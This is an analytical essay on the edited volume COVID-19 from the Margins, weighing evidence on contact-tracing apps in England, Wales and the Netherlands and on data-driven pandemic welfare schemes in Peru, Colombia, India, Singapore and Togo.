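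India had a stronger digital state. In their introduction, Milan and colleagues mention security concerns about how its app, Aarogya Setu, builds on the systems around Aadhaar, the national biometric identity database. In May 2020 the Indian government briefly made the app compulsory for all public and private employees. Under such a rule, a worker without a smartphone risks losing work as well as missing exposure warnings. For this reason, Sánchez-Monedero insists that nobody should suffer for being unable to install an app. That condition seems to me too easily forgotten once employers start asking to see the app.

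### What the NHS app achieved

The best evidence that an app can work with uptake well under 60 per cent comes from England and Wales, where the National Health Service (NHS) launched one on 24 September 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, by Wymant and colleagues at Oxford (2021), evaluated its first three months. According to a summary of the same title by SPS, an NHS pharmacy service, modelling gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted, while a comparison of neighbouring areas with similar populations but different uptake gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). For every additional percentage point of users, cases fell by 0.8 per cent in the model and 2.3 per cent in the comparison.

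People who install a health app may be more careful anyway, which would make the app look more effective than it is. An update on 29 October 2020 helps separate the app's effect from its users' caution. The update made the app more sensitive, so each reported case triggered 2.9 times as many warnings, and the estimated preventive effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. A sudden change in users' caution is unlikely to explain an increase that large.

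Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the model to the whole first year. They multiplied five quantities for each day:

1. the number of people warned;
2. the share of them who were infected;
3. the part of their infectious period that fell between the warning and the moment they found out some other way;
4. the reduction in their risky contacts because of the warning;
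5. the number of later infections that each new infection would have led to.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the app warns 1,000 people, 60 of whom are infected. If the warning reaches those 60 halfway through their infectious period, and they then cut their risky contacts by 60 per cent, the app prevents 60 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18 infections. If each of those infections would have led to a chain of five cases, the app has averted 90 cases.

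On this basis, Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app prevented about one million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). Uptake was far below the famous threshold. After the first few months, about 13.5 million people, 23 per cent of the population, had the app, and not all of them had switched on contact tracing.

The fourth quantity is the least certain, because the app could not record whether people stayed at home. Kendall and colleagues assumed that a warning reduced risky contacts by 60 per cent until mid-May 2021 and by 40 per cent afterwards. The result also depends heavily on the fifth, because with long chains of infection a modest number of cautious users can avert a million cases. The evaluators also had ties to the app, as they included Ferretti and Fraser and staff of the UK Health Security Agency and of Zühlke, an engineering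 firm that worked on it. Still, even the lowest estimates are substantial, and the evidence from the October 2020 update is hard to dismiss.

The chains also offer a reply to the charge of exclusion. A pensioner without a smartphone gets no warning, but she benefits if her grandson is warned and postpones his visit. In her abstract, Milan asks designers to think in terms of interdependence, and an infectious disease already makes people interdependent. But the protection for people without the app depends on how much they mix with people who have it, so residents of a migrant hostel where nobody has it get very little.

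The evaluations don't show who benefited. Kendall and colleagues had only anonymous totals, and they report uptake by district without comparing rich and poor districts. To estimate deaths averted, they assumed that app users and the people they would have infected, directly or indirectly, resembled the population of England. They acknowledge that this is unlikely to hold for short chains of transmission. Their estimate therefore also relies on a standard human, and if users were healthier than average, it overstates the deaths averted among them.

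The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *'Use it or lose it' secret to future pandemic app success* reports significantly lower app uptake among 321 people from six ethnic minority groups, although COVID-19 hit such groups especially hard. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if Milan is right.

Staying at home was the other weak point. The app gave users access to self-isolation payments, so its makers had considered lost wages. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), published on 19 November, found the support inadequate. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary, the inquiry concluded that insufficient financial and practical help made it harder for people to follow isolation rules, and that digitally excluded groups in particular had trouble using the apps.

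False alarms add to the burden. In the first three months, about 6 per cent of the people warned later reported a positive test. The true share infected was probably higher, because contacts without symptoms could not get a free laboratory test until spring 2021. Even so, most people who stayed at home after a warning were probably not infected, and those without sick pay lost the most by doing so.

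### The Dutch app that changed its purpose

Di Salvo and Milan had contrasted Italy with the Netherlands, where parliament was debating the app. But in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, Siffels and Sharon (2024) traced official statements from April to December 2020 and found that debate did not keep the Dutch government to its original aim.

The government announced the app on 7 April to support the municipal health services, which had too few people to trace contacts by hand. By May, officials were describing it as a supplement to the tracers' work and were anxious to keep it from adding to their workload. When the app, CoronaMelder, came out that autumn, its purpose was to find contacts faster than human tracers could, including strangers whom an infected person could not name. The purpose changed partly because Google and Apple supported only decentralised apps, which could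 not give tracers the personal data they needed.

The measure of success changed as well. In April the health minister wanted 60 per cent uptake, but in September he declined to name a number. By November 22.5 per cent of the population had downloaded the app, and he told parliament that tracers had not yet called 99.8 per cent of the people the app had warned. This figure is almost worthless as evidence. It would be just as high if nearly every warning were a false alarm, because no tracer would have called those people.

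Siffels and Sharon call the shortage of tracers an "orphan problem", a problem that prompts a technical project and that officials abandon when the technology does not solve it. CoronaMelder cost 23 million euros. A second app, which did help tracers, appeared nine months later and got much less attention. Neither app could undo the years of budget cuts that had left the health services short of staff.

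I find their account of the neglected tracers convincing, but they go too far in claiming that slow and incomplete tracing was not a problem before the app. Human tracers have never been able to find a stranger on a train. In England, tracers also reached fewer contacts per case when infections surged, while the app could handle any number. Changing a tool's purpose after learning what it can do is reasonable if officials say so openly and keep working on the original problem, but the Dutch government did neither very well.

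### Is "techno-solutionism" an objection?

Siffels and Sharon use the word for policymaking in which officials start with a solution and then adjust the problem to fit it, so the British results do not refute the charge. Taylor (2021), in *There Is an App for That*, also applies the term to rich countries, which had not faced an uncontrolled pandemic since HIV in the 1980s. This lack of experience may help explain why an app looked so attractive to them.

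Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, object that the word has come to signal disapproval. They propose neutral definitions. A "techno-fix" is a technological remedy that leaves habits and social norms largely as they are, such as an electric car that replaces a petrol one. "Techno-solutionism" is an optimistic approach that uses technology to change society, for example by handing government decisions to computers. Whether either is a bad idea then has to be argued case by case, because past failures don't prove the next attempt will fail.

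A contact-tracing app fits neither definition neatly. Like a techno-fix, it leaves society much as it was, but it works only if millions of people change their behaviour when their phones alert them. Most readers will also still take "techno-solutionism" as an accusation, even though two philosophers of technology have redefined it. But Sætra and Selinger are right that critics who use the label must still give reasons. In the Dutch case, the reasons are that the aim shifted and a staff shortage was neglected. In the British case, they are that access was unequal and people told to stay at home were poorly supported. Those are reasons for better sick pay and more help by telephone, but hardly for having had no app.

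## What the book's cases show about welfare and government by data

In the spring of 2020, people who lost their income in a lockdown needed money quickly, and governments had to decide whom to pay. Several chapters of COVID-19 from the Margins describe how officials used databases to make these decisions and who got nothing as a result. These chapters are a good test of the editors' ideas because a missing or wrong record could directly deprive a family of its payment.

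### How the editors made the book

The editors put out a call for blog posts in May 2020 and built the book from what they had received by October. DATACTIVE's *NOW OUT*, the announcement of the book, counts 75 authors, five languages and 282 pages. The editors say they drew on 47 posts, although the table of contents numbers 48 chapters. They sorted them into five themes:

- who gets counted and who does not;
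- older inequalities that the pandemic made worse;
- social policies that rely on data;
- technologies that people put to new uses;
- solidarity and resistance "from below".

Milan and colleagues chose not to update the texts or indicate when each first appeared. They wanted an "instant history" that kept the fear and hope of the moment. This suits a record of experience, but it makes the book harder to use as evidence. For example, the chapter on Peru ends in late May 2020, when the government was still paying out a subsidy, but readers have to work out that end date from dates in the text.

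The five languages are English, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Chinese. Chapters in languages other than English open with a short English abstract but are otherwise untranslated. In the launch talk recorded by Milan and colleagues, Milan said that the editors wanted to reproduce some of the unease that people at the margins feel when others hold a conversation only in English. The editors also think that each language carries its own view of the world, so they published in several languages to make room for Escobar's pluriverse, with its many ways of living and knowing.

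The experiment is milder than it sounds, since 37 of the 48 chapters have English titles and four of the five languages are European. A chapter on the astronomy of the Maxakali, an indigenous people in Brazil, is in English, although two Maxakali co-wrote it. Discomfort can also backfire, because a reader who gives up on the Spanish chapter about murdered women in Mexico learns less about the women than they would have from a translation.

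In *Latin American Visions for a Digital New Deal*, Milan and Treré also use the pluriverse as a principle for designing technology, in opposition to "one-size-fits-all" solutions. They cite, for example, distance teaching in Peru, which left behind rural families without internet, television or radio. In Argentina, by contrast, teachers handed out printed booklets along with bags of food. The booklets are a good example of designing for different lives, though a sensible school administrator could think of them without the idea of the pluriverse.

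### Three injustices of datafied welfare

To analyse such schemes, the editors rely on a list that Masiero and Soumyo Das drew up in 2019, after studying food rations in the Indian state of Karnataka. Milan and colleagues apply its three kinds of injustice to the pandemic:

- **Legal:** a right becomes conditional on registration. A widow entitled to cheap rice gets it only if she has enrolled her fingerprints.
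- **Informational:** people do not know how officials use their data. The widow cannot find out why her name has disappeared from the list.
- **Design-related:** officials build the system mainly to keep out people who are not entitled, and do too little for those whom it wrongly turns away.

Paying someone who is not entitled is an inclusion error, and refusing someone who is entitled is an exclusion error. Stricter checks tend to reduce inclusion errors but increase exclusion errors. Masiero argues that a lockdown makes this trade-off much worse, because many more people need help and the people officials turn away have fewer ways to earn a living.

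The legal injustice is older than datafication, since a paper ration card also makes food conditional on registration. Fingerprint checks add a new risk, because a person who has registered correctly can still be turned away at the shop. In a later study with another co-author, Masiero added a fourth, structural injustice, after finding that a digital welfare scheme in south India reproduced oppressive relations of class and caste.

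### Peru's emergency subsidy

Peru went into quarantine in mid-March 2020. More than 70 per cent of its workers were in the informal sector, on no state or company payroll, and most of them lost their daily income if they stayed at home. On 19 March the government promised 380 soles, about 110 US dollars, to each vulnerable household. Diego Cerna Aragón, who had already studied Peru's welfare algorithms, describes what followed in his chapter of the book edited by Milan and colleagues.

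Officials chose the households from a database called SISFOH, which they normally used to restrict benefits to the poor and extremely poor. They evaluate a household only if it asks. Other households get a default classification based on records such as the census, the property register and electricity consumption. Neither applicants nor local officials know exactly how the calculation works, and the national government defends the secrecy as a protection against cheating.

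Suppose a street vendor in Lima earned just enough before the quarantine and had never applied for benefits. Her default classification places her above the poverty line, which was roughly right in early March. A few days later she has no income, but her census and property records haven't changed, so she gets no subsidy even though the quarantine made her poor.

The first list covered just over two million households, and officials soon saw that it was too short. On 26 March they announced a second subsidy, for independent workers. By mid-April people who had used up their savings and lost their rooms were walking from Lima to their home towns because the government had banned long-distance transport. Fewer than 40 per cent of adults used a bank, so crowds gathered at the branches to collect money or ask whether they would get any. The government later recognised that these crowds had helped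 spread the virus.

On 23 April the government announced a "universal" subsidy for all 6.8 million households without a member on a formal payroll. Officials still used SISFOH, but now to exclude households that did not need help. By 25 May, 3.4 million households had received a subsidy, half the target.

Cerna Aragón blames the decision to meet an emergency with a tool designed to restrain spending. He argues that a lack of money was not the main problem, since the government committed more with each announcement. At the launch recorded by Milan and colleagues, he added that the records were poor and out of date. All three injustices are easy to recognise here, and Peru is the book's clearest case of data poverty.

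But the last subsidy complicates Cerna Aragón's argument. Officials had largely given up looking for the poorest by then, and half the households were still waiting a month later. Some had no bank account, a problem that better records of poverty would not have solved. Cerna Aragón would have preferred a payment to everyone, which would have ended the dispute over who counted as vulnerable, but the state would still have needed a list of people and a way to reach them. His chapter doesn't show how many households went unpaid because of bad records rather than slow banks.

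### Colombia's database and India's fingerprints

Colombia had long used Sisbén, which gives households a score from 0 to 100 based on surveys in poor areas. For the pandemic subsidy, Solidarity Income, the national planning office instead merged records that public bodies and private companies had collected for other purposes. In a chapter of the same book, Joan López writes that when the office published the list of beneficiaries, citizens found identity cards on it that had expired or had never existed. The civil registry then reportedly found nearly 17,000 inconsistent records. Officials replied that this did not matter, because banks checked each person's identity before paying.

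López's main complaint is that people had no part in the process. A Peruvian household could at least ask for an evaluation, whereas a Colombian family could neither correct its data nor challenge the decision. This is a serious flaw in any welfare scheme, whatever its error rate. The 17,000 bad records are weaker evidence of exclusion, since they concern names that should not have been on the list. López concedes that nobody will ever know how many people the cross-checks unfairly left out. López also asks why the office set the cutoff at 8.7 million families when 17 million were at risk of falling into poverty. The chapter does not make clear whether the 17 million were families or individuals, and the comparison is much less damning if they were individuals.

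Better figures are available for India, where the Public Distribution System, the country's largest food programme, sells subsidised food to poor people through a network of shops. Many states require customers to confirm their identity with a fingerprint, which a machine checks against the Aadhaar database. The machines fail, and they often cannot read the fingerprints of elderly people and manual labourers. They also do little to stop shopkeepers from recording a full ration and handing over less.

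Masiero's chapter reports a large experiment in the state of Jharkhand, published in April 2020. The 23 per cent of recipients who had not linked their Aadhaar details to the benefit rolls lost 10 per cent of their benefits, and 3 per cent received nothing. Because it was an experiment, it is much stronger evidence than the other cases that the data requirement itself did harm. But the harm came from the ordinary system, not the pandemic.

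During the pandemic, several states suspended the fingerprint check because people could catch the virus from the machines. In *Latin American Visions for a Digital New Deal*, Milan and Treré suggest that the risk of infection interrupted the distribution of rations and may have left people hungry. But in Masiero's account, the states kept distributing food without the check, and Milan and colleagues say that suspending it reduced the danger of exclusion. They add that a 2013 law had widened the programme's coverage and that India had surplus stocks from which it could give poor people double rations. So the programme wrongly refused some people, but it was also one of the best means of feeding the rest.

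### Singapore's dormitories

Singapore had only 266 cases and no deaths by March 2020, and it looked like a model for other countries. By early May it had 23,000 cases, 90 per cent of them linked to crowded dormitories for migrant workers. Irene Poetranto, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, and Justin Lau write in their chapter that researchers and activists had warned about these workers' health for years.

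Later figures are even more lopsided. *Burden of chronic diseases in migrant workers (MW) in Singapore* gives 54,506 confirmed cases among dormitory workers in 2020, or 93 per cent of the national total. *Decreased dengue transmission in migrant worker populations in Singapore* gives only about 2,000 cases between March and August in the general population of more than five million. Blood tests later revealed another 98,289 past infections in the dormitories, according to government figures reported in Thai PBS World's *Half of Singapore’s migrant workers in dormitories have COVID-19*. This brought the total to 47 per cent of residents, with almost two previously undetected infections for every confirmed one.

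The undetected infections fit the idea of data poverty, as does the finding that many of the workers' chronic diseases were newly diagnosed. But Singapore had plenty of test kits, the warnings were public, and neither better data nor a better app would have made the workers' rooms less crowded.

Being counted also had drawbacks. *Differential impacts of health systems and sociocultural environment on vulnerable populations* reports that the government gave dormitory workers priority for tests and stationed doctors and nurses on site, but isolated all the dormitories. Several workers attempted suicide there. These men were now highly visible to the state, but it still treated them differently from everyone else.

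### Solidarity from below

In Brazil, volunteers compiled COVID-19 figures themselves instead of waiting for the state. The Ministry of Health published figures only by state and, for a week in June 2020, removed the total number of cases and deaths from its website. On 20 March, Álvaro Justen, founder of the non-profit Brasil.IO, had asked on Twitter for help collecting better figures. Thirty-four volunteers, mostly data journalists and programmers, replied. Peter Füssy's chapter recounts how they spent a weekend copying numbers by hand from hundreds of state health bulletins. Their database eventually covered more than 5,500 municipalities, and newspapers and scientists used it. It recorded a thousand deaths six days before the ministry announced that number.

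The result is impressive, but the volunteers depended on what health departments and notaries had already recorded. Although they could correct a government that hid or delayed figures, they had no way to count sick people whom nobody had tested.

Other groups supplied food. In Argentina, five women who organised through WhatsApp cooked for a hundred families every Saturday, and a 22-year-old volleyball player and his friends handed out more than 200 meals in one day. Neighbours in central Madrid ran a food bank for 55 families a week. In the same region, the authorities had replaced school lunches for about 11,500 poor children with pizzas, burgers and sandwiches from two restaurant chains.

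Milan and colleagues write that such groups "filled" the gap in social protection in many countries, but judging by the numbers in the chapters, they filled only a small part of it. The article also presents the Argentine groups as helping people left out of the state's emergency income, whereas Raquel Tarullo's chapter describes widespread poverty and does not discuss whom the scheme excluded. Networks of friends, unlike a register, don't require people to prove that they qualify. But help travels through existing contacts, so someone with few friends or no phone can easily go without.

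The editors nevertheless build a political programme on this kind of self-help. Milan and Treré draw on the Andean idea of *buen vivir*, or living well together and with nature, and want communities to have more control over technology and depend less on companies and the state. Communities should certainly have a say in how welfare works. But a group of neighbours cooking for a hundred families could not also send 380 soles to 6.8 million households, so control over the state's databases probably matters more than independence from them.

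### Togo's phone records

The book's contributors were self-selected. Milan and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic hit many people too hard for them to contribute, and that small island communities, disabled people and care workers are under-represented. A call for untold stories of the pandemic will also attract accounts of failure, since few people write about subsidies that arrive on time. The chapters on Peru and Colombia do not compare the schemes with an alternative, so they show that government by data can fail badly, but not whether it fails more often than government without data.

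*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison in Togo, a West African country of about eight million people. Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. In April 2020 the government launched Novissi, an emergency scheme that paid people through their mobile phones. The government first used the voter register to find informal workers around the capital, and about 510,000 people received payments. It later worked with the charity GiveDirectly and the research team to reach the poorest people in the countryside.

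The team first used estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons (Togo's smallest districts). It then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living conditions, trained a machine-learning model to recognise how poorer people used their phones, and applied the model to other subscribers to rank them by estimated poverty. The budget covered 29 per cent of people in these areas, so the test counted how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method missed.

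| Method of choosing recipients | Poorest people missed, rural scheme | Poorest people missed, simulated national scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
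| Full household register with a well-calibrated poverty test | no data | 37% |

In the rural scheme, the phone method reached 47 of every 100 people in the target group, eight more than choosing whole prefectures would have. The rule used in the first phase did worse than chance at finding the poorest, although the government had meant it for people who had lost their work. The Togo case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that more data must make exclusion worse. It also supports the editors' worry about missing data, because a good household register would have done considerably better.

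More than half of the poorest were still missed, and the 53 per cent leaves out anyone without a phone. In the countryside, 71 per cent of men had one but only 33 per cent of women. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could check this only for households whose phone records they had. Other people never heard of the scheme or gave up on the registration menu. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried eventually succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these hurdles were independent of one another, the scheme would have reached

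0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47 ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 per cent of the poorest. The real figure may differ, because the hurdles overlap.

Phone data also go out of date. When the model or the records were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing by district. A farmer whom the model ranks too high would also find it hard to contest a score that combines many details of his phone use, and on this point López's objection applies to Togo as much as to Colombia.

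The evidence from Togo is also relevant to Cerna Aragón's case for paying everyone. Four million dollars divided among the 154,238 people who registered would have given each about 26 dollars. Assuming that a dollar does more good for a poorer person, Aiken and colleagues calculate that every targeting method they studied would have done more good than these equal payments, provided officials chose the right number of recipients. But they hold the budget fixed, whereas Peru's government kept finding more money. Targeting makes most sense where money is short and officials have fresh data. Peru in March 2020 had more money than Togo, but its data predated the quarantine.
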